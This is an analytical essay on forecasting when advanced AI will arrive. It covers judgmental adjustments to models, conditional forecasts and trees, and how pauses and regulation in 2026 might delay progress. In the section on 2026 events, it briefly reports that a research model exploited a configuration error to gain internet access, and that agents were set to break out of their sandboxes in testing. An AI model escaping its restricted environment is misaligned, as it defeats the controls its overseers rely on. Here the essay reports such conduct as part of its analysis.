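| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland now gives a 10% chance of a wait beyond October 2070, in a forecast that excludes bans. In December, he gave the same chance of a wait beyond 2085, but it wasn't clear whether he was counting bans. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the 15-year change comes from new evidence and how much from the change in the question.

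The new condition is also vague about recessions and lost chips. The only example the authors give of what it excludes is a government intervening to slow AI. Their model already allows for slower compute growth as companies reach limits on investment and chip production. A forecaster could treat a slump in investment as one of those limits, or as a failure to go as fast as is feasible.

The group still calls its adjusted figures "all-things-considered", though they now account only for technical factors. Halstead gives the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030. A reader who thinks there is a 20% chance that some interruption would prevent it would lower this to 48%.

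The model's unadjusted probabilities were 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and subtracted about ten percentage points from each. Some of the factors he considered pointed to an earlier date, including evidence that AI is getting better at choosing research directions and his higher expectations for spending on AI infrastructure. But he worried that AI's poor judgment or misbehaviour might limit how much it helps programmers, and he thought "unknown unknowns" should push the median later. He didn't quantify any of these factors, so the effect of the investment boom, the only outside event among them, is unknown.

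Lifland again moved his forecast later to account for unknown mistakes and data limits, though by less than before because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly. Kokotajlo moved his date one month earlier because events seemed to be unfolding at about 75% of the speed of the AI 2027 scenario, a pace that would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027.

A forecaster's judgment can change an input by more than it changes the output. One of the group's methods starts with coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The time until the Automated Coder is

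wait = D × log₂[(U − 1) ÷ (u − 1)]

where u is uplift today, U is uplift when the Automated Coder arrives, and D is the time in which uplift minus 1 doubles. Kokotajlo's medians are a twofold uplift today, a twentyfold uplift at the end and a doubling time of 5 months. The wait is then 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied that uplift was doubling about every 3.5 months, after a correction for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo used a doubling time of 5 months, partly because two researchers he respects thought that uplift was growing more slowly. With 3.5 months, the method gives November 2027. The longer doubling time therefore made this method's date about six months later, six times the adjustment he made to the final forecast.

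### November 2026: a surprise in the other direction

Less than three months later, the group changed its forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI.

METR's report on the acceleration at Anthropic had the biggest influence. The group calculated from it that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's August distribution, the most aggressive of the three, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

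The new milestone is harder to reach than the Automated Coder, for which Lifland's median forecast in August was January 2030. He has therefore moved his forecast at least two years earlier on technical evidence alone.

The group made part of this change systematically. It ran its model many times with different inputs and kept only the runs in which AI had produced a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026. In those runs, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. This adjustment follows from a stated observation, and someone with the model can repeat it, unlike a guess about unknown mistakes. But when only a few per cent of runs fit the evidence, the model may be wrong, and the remaining runs may be a poor guide to what comes next. The group looked for the fault but reached no strong conclusion. Its simpler methods mostly give dates between late 2027 and mid-2028.

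These forecasts assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which differs slightly from the condition the group adopted in August. A depression would not be a deliberate slowdown, and neither, from the AI companies' point of view, would the loss of Taiwan's chip factories. Read literally, the November forecasts should therefore include the chance of both, but none of the methods in the summary estimates it. The group also calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, so it hopes the assumption will be wrong.

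In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and notes that the dates would move later if companies or governments limited the pace of development.

The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks arrives before 2028. Tadepalli (2026) objects to this forecast in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. Tadepalli had largely confirmed METR's findings in an earlier post, but points out that they concern only the automation of AI research. They give no new evidence on whether AI will get stuck because data on other kinds of work is hard to collect. Tadepalli also thinks that extra compute for experiments probably drove some of the acceleration. If so, the forecast depends more on continued investment than the group's figure of 1.7 suggests.

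### Whether lengthening the forecast was right

The April 2025 adjustments drew little criticism because there was little detail to criticise. A computational physicist who reviewed the group's models and code that year wrote thousands of words about them, but set aside the overall forecast because the group had published no further information about it.

The physicist did find that judgment already dominated the models. In one version of the time-horizon model, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and every later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. All the doublings together, however many there are, then take

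4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

so the time horizon becomes infinite within four years, even if AI starts out able to do only tasks that take a nanosecond. Lifland gave growth of this general kind a 45% chance. Whether to include this curve probably mattered more to the date than any plausible recession.

Lifland replied that he strongly favoured intuitive adjustments to quantitative estimates. He would have liked more evidence for the model's assumptions, but thought a forecast limited to well-measured quantities would have to leave out highly relevant factors. That is a good defence of using judgment, but it doesn't explain why the overall forecast moved by two years instead of one or five. Lifland also conceded that he had probably tuned some inputs unintentionally to fit his existing beliefs. The group later added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on judgment.

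He later argued that his instinct to lengthen the forecast had been correct. The model's forecast for the superhuman coder was December 2028 and his was 2030, which he thought looked closer to the truth. His revisions in May 2025 gave this some support by moving the two models' medians to 2029 and 2030. The group also found a coding error, of the kind he had suspected, that had made the benchmark model's median about nine months too early.

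But no superhuman coder existed when he made the claim in December 2025, or when he repeated it in August 2026. He was comparing an old forecast with his newer beliefs, and those beliefs changed in November. If AI can replace the best human researchers in 2027, superhuman coding will probably arrive at about the same time, and the model's original dates of 2027 and 2028 will have been closer than his date of 2030. The large mistake found after August also made the model too slow. Halstead and Lifland had both moved their forecasts later to allow for unknown mistakes, so if METR is right, their adjustments made the error worse.

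METR may not be right, and other data suggest the opposite. Naam finds that the length of the research tasks that AI handles with 80% reliability inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than it would have under the AI 2027 scenario or METR's trend. The AI Futures Project estimated in August that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, and in November that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Whether an adjustment looks good depends on which of these measures is used to judge it.

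### What sales forecasters have learned

Companies that forecast their sales have the same problem but many more results to learn from. Software projects future sales from past sales, and planners then adjust the figures by hand for events the software doesn't account for, such as a promotion. In *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues compared more than 60,000 of these forecasts with actual sales at four companies.

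The planners' changes improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies. Large changes tended to help more, presumably because planners made them when they knew something definite. Small changes often made forecasts worse. Planners were also much more likely to improve a forecast by lowering it than by raising it, because they were too optimistic about sales.

These results support Lifland's view that people should be free to overrule a model. They support his reasons less, because suspecting that the software may contain mistakes is very different from knowing about next month's promotion. Planners might as well skip changes as small as Kokotajlo's one month. The comparison is limited because planners find out every month how wrong their last forecast was and can correct a habit of optimism, while people forecasting the Automated Coder can't learn this way because it will arrive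 only once.

Asking for reasons may help. Goodwin's *Improving the Voluntary Integration of Statistical Forecasts and Judgment* (2000) reports an experiment in which people made fewer needless changes to a statistical forecast when they had to give a reason for each one.

### An adjustment that others can check

The AI Futures Project could give each outside event a separate line, as Lifland did for complex codebases in 2025. The example below uses a milestone three years away. Its delays and the chance of an invasion come from the earlier examples in which algorithmic progress slows down or speeds up along with compute. The two 20% figures are invented.

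| Event | Chance | Effect if it happens | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion of Taiwan | 14% | 2.3 years later | 3.9 months later |
| Spending growth falls by half for three years | 20% | 10.5 months later | 2.1 months later |
| Spending growth rises by half for three years | 20% | 7.5 months earlier | 1.5 months earlier |
| All three | | | 4.5 months later |

The total is far smaller than the 18 months that Lifland added in December 2025 or the two to three years he added that April, and the median would move by even less than the average. To justify adding two years on these grounds, a forecaster would have to defend much higher probabilities or much longer delays. Regulation would need a separate estimate, which might be the largest.

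The table also makes the forecaster look for events that would bring the date forward. Forecasters should likewise consider that unknown mistakes in a model could move the date in either direction. A forecaster who always lengthens the forecast to allow for such mistakes should be able to show that past models predicted progress that was too fast. The group's own models have had a coding error in one direction and, if METR is right, a larger surprise in the other. This record is better evidence for a wider range of dates than for a later median.

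Forecasters should ideally settle the lines of such a table before they see the date it produces, because otherwise they can keep adding doubts until the date feels right. In August, the group's members tried to choose their inputs without looking at the results. They disclosed one exception: Lifland had seen the simple uplift method's results before he set his own uplift inputs.

Afterwards someone has to score both forecasts, which is possible only if the forecaster has published the model's probability and the adjusted one, as Halstead did. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

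| Chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 | Score if it arrives | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Model: 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Halstead: 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

His adjustment improves the score by 0.13 if there is no Automated Coder by then and worsens it by 0.07 if there is one, so it is worth making if the true chance of one is below 65%. One result would provide very little evidence about his judgment, so shorter-term predictions are more useful, such as the August model's probability of a 1.7-fold speed-up. That prediction missed, and the group deserves credit for reporting this itself.

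Halstead's 60% forecast may never be scored. It assumes progress as fast as is technically feasible, so if the Automated Coder hasn't arrived by January 2030, someone could cite a pause, a new law or a cancelled data centre as evidence that the condition failed. To prevent this, the forecasters would need to decide now which events would void the forecast, such as a government order that stops large training runs for more than six months.

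## Conditional questions and conditional trees

Halstead's 60% assumes that nothing holds AI back, and Halstead gives no forecast for the case where something does. A conditional pair covers both cases by forecasting the milestone once if an event happens and once if it doesn't.

Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance of war, a 30% chance of AGI by some date if there is a war, and a 50% chance if there isn't. The headline forecast is 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.50, or 46%. A war would lower the chance of AGI by 20 points, but the risk of war lowers the headline by only 4, because

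change in headline = P(event) × (difference between the two forecasts)

Large disagreements about a war's effect can therefore produce similar headline forecasts. Someone who thinks a war would make no difference would publish 50%, and someone who thinks it would rule out AGI by that date would publish 40%. Readers who have both conditional forecasts can also update to 30% if war breaks out, or to 50% once the danger has passed.

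### Pairs on forecasting platforms

Conditional pairs on AGI dates are rare. Metaculus has hosted two about slowdowns, Metaculus' *3 AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026?* and Metaculus' *US restricts compute before 2026?*, which showed these median dates in June 2026:

| Event | Milestone | Date if it happens | Date if it doesn't | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026 | AGI | May 2030 | April 2028 | 15 |
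| The United States restricts compute before 2026 | AI that can develop AI software | July 2028 | April 2027 | 12 |

The forecasters expected delays of about 25 and 15 months if the two events happened. Neither did, so Metaculus annulled those forecasts, and their accuracy cannot be tested.

The April 2028 date now applies to the real world, so it should match the estimate from Metaculus' main AGI question, which about 1,900 people have answered. Instead, it is more than two years earlier. This difference between the two groups of forecasters is roughly as large as the delay that the conditional pair was supposed to measure.

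The closest thing to a conditional forecast about war is *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, a market on the play-money betting site Manifold. In December 2025, its 15 traders put the chance at 18%, so they thought it more likely that lost chips would outweigh extra military research. The market covers only the direction of the effect, not its size.

In a footnote to its AGI forecasts, the forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) wrote that AGI was "roughly 20% more likely" if there was no trouble across the Taiwan Strait, and called this highly uncertain. If the group meant one fifth higher than its headline forecast, readers can calculate the chance of AGI given trouble, but they have to assume a probability of trouble. For example, with a headline forecast of 50% and a 30% chance of trouble, AGI would have a 60% chance without trouble and a 27% chance with it. With a 20% chance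 of trouble, the 27% falls to 10%. If the chance of trouble is below about 17%, the forecast given trouble would have to be negative, which is impossible.

No platform seems to have a conditional pair on AGI and an investment crash. Metaculus users have listed a bursting AI bubble among the "key factors" on the AGI question, but key factors don't include forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* names "Will the AI bubble pop?" as one of the important questions that the big prediction markets may be missing, and notes that such questions are often long-term, conditional or hard to settle.

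### What the policy workshop found

In 2023 Metaculus ran a two-day workshop with the Future of Life Institute, the advocacy group behind that year's open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports the results.

About 20 forecasters and specialists started from four scenarios for 2030. In one, society has chosen to stop AI development at roughly the level of GPT-5. In another, a company's secret project has led to human extinction. The participants identified developments that would lead towards each scenario and then forecast them in pairs. For some pairs, they estimated how an event would change the chance of a policy, and for others, how a policy would change the chance of a dangerous development.

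| Forecast | If the condition holds | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| US limits on training compute by 2025, if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happens first | 30% | 10% |
| AI agents that repeatedly improve themselves, if the law stops language models from calling themselves | 67% | 90% |
| The same, if the law also bans releasing powerful models openly | 60% | 90% |

Participants thought a law against models calling themselves would reduce the chance of self-improvement by 23 percentage points, but gave such a law only a 7% chance by 2027. Their overall forecast for self-improvement is therefore 88.4%, less than two points below their forecast if no such law passes.

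To count as a "moderate AI catastrophe", an event needed only to alarm a senior official of one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council enough to prompt a public statement. Participants gave this an 80% chance by 2030. If that risk was constant over time, the chance before 2025 was about one in three, which implies a 17% chance of compute limits by 2025. Yet participants gave compute limits only a 15% chance by 2027. On average, only five or six people answered each question, so some inconsistency isn't surprising.

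The participants estimated the chances of two events that could delay AGI. They gave a 16% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty on transparency about large training runs by 2030, and a 50% chance that three of the largest labs would jointly commit to constraining AI before 2027. The published results do not include a date for AGI itself.

### How the conditional-trees study worked

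A conditional tree links several events, each of which can change the probability of later events and of a final outcome. In *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used trees to find which questions are worth asking. Their final outcome was human extinction caused by AI before 2100, with extinction defined as a world population below 5,000.

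The researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first gave their probability of extinction. They then looked for an event that was at least 10% likely to happen, usually by 2030, and that would change their probability a lot. Supposing that event had happened, they looked for another by 2050 and then another by 2070. People who expected rapid AI progress found those years too late, so the interviewers began letting them choose their own. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the best questions.

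The team turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and the team used these forecasts to help choose 13 for a longer survey, with about 20 minutes per question. Eleven experts also answered some of the 13.

The researchers scored each question by how much uncertainty about extinction its answer would be expected to remove. The uncertainty about an outcome with probability p is

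H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 when p is 50% and 0 when the outcome is certain. If C is the event and U the final outcome, the share of uncertainty removed is

score = 1 − [P(C) × H(P(U | C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U | not C))] ÷ H(P(U))

In the war example, the forecaster's uncertainty starts at H(0.46), or 0.995. Learning whether there will be a war reduces it to an average of 0.2 × 0.881 + 0.8 × 1, or 0.976, so the question scores about 1.9%. If the chance of war were 2% instead of 20%, the score would drop to about 0.2%. A question scores well only if the event is reasonably likely and would change the forecast a lot.

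The superforecasters' answers gave these average scores:

| Event | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
| AI systems shut many people out of their money, elections, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning reaches a set level | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable an AI that seeks power | 1.59% |
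| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 1.37% |
| AI matches human intelligence (popular platform question) | 0.14% |
| Governments restrict compute (popular platform question) | 0.13% |

Nine of the 13 questions from the interviews scored higher than all ten popular platform questions used for comparison. Experts and superforecasters agreed on the best question for 2030, the one about AI shutting people out. But one enthusiastic respondent raised its score considerably, and every question had at least one respondent who would learn little or nothing from the answer. With so few respondents, the ranking could easily change in a larger study.

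Even the best question leaves almost 94% of the uncertainty unresolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* similarly reports that one of the project's best questions would be expected to close only 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap between worried and sceptical forecasters when it is settled in 2030.

### A tree for the arrival of AGI

These scores can't be reused for timelines. Knowing whether compute will be restricted may barely change a superforecaster's estimate of extinction risk but considerably change their estimate of when AGI will arrive. A timeline tree therefore needs its own events and final question.

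The invented tree below covers possible events before 2030 and ends with the question of whether AGI arrives by 2035. The chance of a war over Taiwan is 15%. The chance of a depression is 30% if there is a war and 5% if there isn't. The chance of a US-China treaty to limit AI is 5% after a war and 10% otherwise.

| War | Depression | Treaty | Chance of this path | AGI by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
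| No | No | No | 72.7% | 60% |
| No | No | Yes | 8.1% | 30% |
| No | Yes | No | 3.8% | 45% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.4% | 20% |
| Yes | No | No | 10.0% | 45% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.5% | 20% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 4.3% | 30% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.2% | 10% |

Multiplying the last two columns in each row and adding the results gives an overall probability of about 54%, six points below the 60% forecast without disruption. The tree also contains a pair of conditional forecasts for each event.

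| Event | AGI by 2035 if it happens | AGI by 2035 if it doesn't | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 28.5% | 56.3% | 1.9% |
| War | 39.3% | 56.3% | 1.1% |
| Depression | 35.6% | 55.5% | 0.9% |

With these numbers, the forecaster would learn most from the treaty question, even though a war is likelier than a treaty.

The tree should ask about a US–China treaty limiting AGI rather than any treaty that controls or monitors AI development, because a treaty that only required monitoring might not delay AGI at all. In 2026, 110 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 5% chance to a US–China treaty limiting AGI before 2030. On Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, 22 forecasters had given the broader kind of treaty a 16% chance by 2030.

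### Why a treaty can make AGI look closer

In the last table, the chance of AGI is about 20 points lower with a depression than without one. On paths that differ only in whether there is a depression, it is 10 or 15 points lower. The gap is larger in the table because wars make depressions more likely, so futures with a depression also contain more wars, and some of the gap is due to those wars.

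The main weakness of conditional forecasts is that the forecast given an event can differ from the event's effect, as in the earlier example of governments alarmed by fast progress. McCaslin and colleagues deliberately allowed non-causal links, which suits their purpose because an event can be informative without causing anything. But the difference is a serious problem for someone deciding whether to sign a treaty.

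The error can even reverse the sign. Suppose again that AI is equally likely to be advancing fast or slowly, but now alarmed governments sign a treaty that slows AI without stopping it.

| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a treaty | 40% | 5% |
| AGI by 2032 with a treaty | 60% | 10% |
| AGI by 2032 without a treaty | 80% | 20% |

A treaty makes AGI by 2032 less likely whether AI progress is fast or slow. Yet AGI arrives by then in 54% of the futures with a treaty and only 43% of those without one, because eight in nine treaties are signed when progress is fast and AGI is more likely anyway. If governments signed a treaty regardless of AI's progress, the chance would be 35%, compared with 50% if they never signed one.

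Real forecasts show the same pattern. In July 2025, Metaculus' *Human/Machine Intelligence Parity by 2040?* had forecasts from 52 people. They gave the United States a 30% chance of restricting compute before 2050 if AI matches human intelligence by 2040, and a 15% chance if it doesn't. Bayes' rule turns the pair around. Someone who starts with a 50% chance of parity by 2040 should raise it to 67% on learning that the United States will restrict compute, and lower it to 45% on learning that it won't. Surely nobody thinks that restricting compute speeds AI up. (The effect is much smaller for someone who starts at 96%, the figure in November 2025 for Anthony's *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (2016). That person would move to 98% or 95%.)

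Aldred raised a related puzzle about the trees study in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. The experts thought extinction was much more likely if AI systems had shut people out of money or elections by 2030. Such an event would be evidence that AI is dangerous, but it could also scare governments into making AI safer. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that those experts might not expect such an event to provoke a useful response. In the institute's other project, a largely overlapping group of worried participants said they would become less worried after warning shots that killed many people or caused great damage, mostly because they expected a strong reaction.

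One remedy is to add the common cause to the tree. If forecasters answer separately for fast and slow progress, as in the treaty example, the treaty's effect has the right sign again. This works only for causes that the forecasters have thought of. It may also be unnecessary if people already answer the causal question by mistake instead of the conditional one. The 15 forecasters who expected a 25-month delay from constraints on AI labs may have imagined the labs slowing down without considering what conditions would lead them to do so.

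Another remedy is to ask for the effect directly. *Long list of AI questions* suggests forecasting how much less computing power a dollar would buy one, two, five and ten years after an invasion of Taiwan than if there had been no invasion. That is the right comparison, but nobody could ever settle the question because, as a commenter on the Manifold war market put it, nobody can know the counterfactual "when you're down one timeline".

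### Getting people to answer

Conditional questions attract few forecasters because careful work on them rarely earns credit when the condition is unlikely. If a treaty has a 5% chance of being agreed, there is a 95% chance that the platform will annul any forecast of what happens after it. In May 2026, Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* had 938 traders, while 15 had bet on what a war would do to AI timelines.

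Metaculus tried to attract more people with its Conditional Cup, a tournament with a new pair every week. In one pair, *US TikTok ban or forced sale?*, forecasters gave a US–China AI treaty a 1% chance if the United States acted against TikTok and 5% if it didn't. The United States acted and no treaty followed, so Metaculus could score the 1%. Choosing events that will soon be decided makes scoring possible, but this pair still attracted only 11 people.

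Long waits make the problem worse. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series of questions based on the study, runs until July 2100. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* explains that the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament avoided the wait by using reciprocal scoring for long-run questions. This method rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say, so the organisers can pay them at once. But it gives forecasters less reason to report a good argument if they think the others will miss it.

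Long bets on betting markets also tie up traders' money. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, someone apparently speaking for Manifold mentioned two possible solutions: lending traders money against their bets, and perpetual swaps, which are contracts with no end date.

Trees also take a lot of work to build. McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews and using language models to write some of the questions. Molly tried the second idea in a small contest at a 2023 forecasting event, where participants judged questions without knowing who had written them. On average, they rated questions from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 as more informative than questions written by people in the room. Current models are far more capable, so writing a tree's questions should now take little work, and finding enough good forecasters to answer them is harder.

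## Regulation and backlash as responses to AI progress

In the treaty example, governments were more likely to act when AI was advancing fast. Few timeline models include this link. Cotra's biological anchors, Epoch AI's Direct Approach and METR's trend line have no step in which better AI makes a ban or a war more likely. Forecasters who expect a reaction disagree about when it will come, and some leave it out of their forecast dates.

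### Who expects a reaction

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect progress toward AGI to raise the odds of regulation and war because it will frighten people. They picture people fearing for their jobs as computers that can think and talk get cheaper every year. A country such as Russia might expect American AGI to destroy its exports and military power, and might attack first. Their estimate of a 70% chance that regulation won't derail AGI already assumes this fear, so a reader who lowers it because AI is starting to alarm people would count the same reaction twice.

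In its notes to AI 2027, the AI Futures Project called major government intervention unlikely before anyone builds an automated research engineer, and predicted that governments would consider "extreme moves" after that. If so, a forecast of the Automated Coder needs almost no allowance for regulation, because governments would start to react at about the time it arrives. A forecast of superintelligence may need a large allowance, since superintelligence would come later.

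The group has also run more than 30 sessions of a four-hour exercise in which players act out what happens from that point on. Most sessions still end with someone building superintelligence. In some, China invades Taiwan, and a few escalate to a world war. These sessions are weak evidence about real governments, but they suggest that governments could consider extreme moves and still not stop AI.

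*My AI Opinions* gives a 15% chance that talks with China would produce a well-designed pause in AI if the United States decided today that it wanted one. It gives a 40% chance that the two countries agree to one at some time before humans lose the ability to stop AI. The second figure doesn't assume that the United States is willing, but it is higher because it leaves time for an AI-caused disaster, growing public alarm or a new American government.

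But the post's dates for AGI, including a 50% chance by 2034, assume no international pause. Multiplying that 50% by the 60% chance of no pause could overstate the reduction, because many pauses might come after AGI. If half of the pauses came early enough to prevent AGI by 2034, and pauses were equally likely whether AI progress was fast or slow, the chance of AGI by then would be 40%. The post suggests that pauses are more likely when AI takes longer, so the true reduction should be somewhat smaller.

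### A risk per year or a risk per step

Suppose AI has to pass eight more levels of ability to reach a milestone. It is equally likely to pass two levels a year and arrive in four years, or one level a year and arrive in eight. Suppose also that any government measure to slow AI lasts at least ten years.

If the risk of a brake is a constant 5% a year, the total risk is 18% in the fast world and 33% in the slow one, or about 26% on average. If each level instead carries a risk of about 3.7%, the total is 26% in both worlds.

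| Risk of a brake | Total risk, fast world | Total risk, slow world | Milestone within five years | Milestone within eight years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 18% | 33% | 41% | 74% |
| 3.7% a level | 26% | 26% | 37% | 74% |

The chance within eight years is the same in both cases, but four percentage points of it shift from the early years to the later ones. Fast progress leaves less time for a constant yearly risk to occur, but that protection disappears if AI itself provokes the slowdown.

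The risk per level works out to 7.4% a year in the fast world and 3.7% a year in the slow one. A simulation that draws the speed of AI progress and the yearly risk independently would miss this correlation and make early dates look too likely.

The error is larger if governments react to the speed of AI progress as well as to AI's ability. In the first section's example of alarmed governments, progress was fast enough to reach the milestone by 2032 in half the worlds, and governments did not intervene in 75% of all worlds. Multiplying those figures gives 37.5%, but the true chance of reaching the milestone by 2032 was 30%.

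Governments also need time to act, which has the opposite effect. Suppose AI alarms legislators when it passes the fifth of the eight levels, and a law takes two years to pass and enforce. The law then takes effect a year before the milestone in the slow world and six months after it in the fast world. The correlation can therefore be positive or negative, depending on whether faster progress affects regulation more by alarming governments or by leaving them less time to act.

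According to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, the AI Futures Project's default trajectory has only two months between AI that beats top experts at nearly everything and superintelligence. On that trajectory, a government that waited for expert-beating AI before acting would have almost no time to prevent superintelligence.

### What happened in 2026

Events in 2026 give some evidence of how companies and governments react to AI progress. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, within nine hours on 12 September, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development. Such statements are easy to make, but some companies and one state government did stop work for a while.

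| Action | Trigger | Scope | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | A research model got limited access to the internet | Training of the most capable models | Less than a month |
| Texas halt on data centres | Worries about electricity, water and household bills | Grid connections from August, environmental permits from September | About two months for the permits |
| Anthropic's November delay | The company's own higher safety standard | Pretraining of the next flagship model | At least six weeks |

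OpenAI's pause in frontier training is the clearest case of AI itself causing a slowdown in AI development. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the model had exploited a configuration error. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred. If more capable models find more ways to escape, the timing of such pauses is likely to depend more on how capable AI is than on the date.

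Amodei said that no safety incident had caused Anthropic's delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company wanted stronger safeguards before it trained its next generation of models, so it postponed pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, from November to January. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for part of the delay. Amodei also said the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its security by January.

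Texas Governor Greg Abbott halted new grid connections for data centres on 3 August and environmental permits on 21 September, as Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026) describes. He was responding to construction rather than to AI's abilities, so a similar halt could occur even if companies spend heavily and the AI disappoints. A forecasting model would need to link this kind of restriction to investment rather than ability.

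The halt was also weaker than it sounded. The grid operator had already planned to audit several of the projects (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*), so some of the delay might have happened without the order. In October, campaigners noticed that the state was still approving some construction permits. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that the regulator then suspended those permits but restarted its normal reviews in November. The regulator has since approved an air pollution permit for a $24 billion SpaceX project, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

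The Texas halt may resume. Abbott lost his re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January and has promised to stop data centre projects until lawmakers pass stricter rules. A forecaster who recorded the halt as a finished two-month delay would miss this possibility.

OpenAI also paused some training in August 2026 and shelved the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic paused some of its training environments that year. Shelving a release can delay AGI as LEAP defines it, because the definition requires the system to be on sale, but it would not necessarily delay the Automated Coder.

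### Why the brakes have been light

If the whole industry had stopped for both OpenAI's September pause and the six weeks Anthropic has planned, the total delay would have been about two and a half months at most. The companies didn't stop together, so the effect on the date of the first AGI is smaller. When the leading company pauses alone,

delay to the first AGI ≤ the smaller of (length of the pause, lead over the nearest rival)

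If the leader stops for six weeks, a rival two weeks behind can reach the same point two weeks after the leader would have.

This is one reason companies want everyone to slow down at once, but rivalry makes that hard to arrange. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles. Anthropic has since raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, and its new shareholders may not welcome a long pause.

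The federal government's main response so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe as a set of voluntary commitments that six American companies signed in September. On 3 December, officials and companies agreed that each company would hire an external auditor by the end of the year and aim to have a board committee review its compliance by the end of January (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). These steps might uncover problems that lead to a pause, but none of them slows AI by itself.

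Amodei wants legal limits on AI development. He has proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to help develop the next one, and suggested that the government be able to block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that big companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

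The proposed pause would delay each new model. If AGI is four models away, the pauses would add at most 8 to 12 months, whether those models would otherwise take two years or four. The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models during each pause.

The record so far suggests that AI progress provokes frequent reactions but only short delays. But that record covers less than a year, and the AI systems expected to provoke the strongest reactions don't exist yet. This makes it poor evidence of how governments would treat AI that had put millions of people out of work, though it is good evidence of how they treat today's AI.

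### Whether forecasters moved their dates

The best-known forecasts instead moved toward earlier dates. In August, Lifland and colleagues said their timelines were slightly shorter than before. Between then and November, Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to thezvi, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic.

The year's pauses could hardly have moved these dates later, because Lifland and colleagues exclude any substantial deliberate slowdown from their forecast. It isn't clear when a slowdown becomes substantial. Anthropic's six-week pause presumably doesn't qualify, but if the company extended it through most of 2027, critics and defenders of the forecast could disagree about whether the forecast still applied.

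The evidence that shortened the forecasts also led to calls for a pause. The AI Futures Project called for one within a week of METR's report, and Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, has done so too. Mother Jones points out that people with such short timelines are still a small group and that others dispute their premises, so their alarm may not spread to voters.

Voters and legislators are more likely to react to AI's visible effects than to its test scores. If Naam is right about the gap between METR's tasks and real work, the scores could rise a long way before most people notice much change, and the political reaction would come late.

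### What "AI 2040: Plan A" assumes

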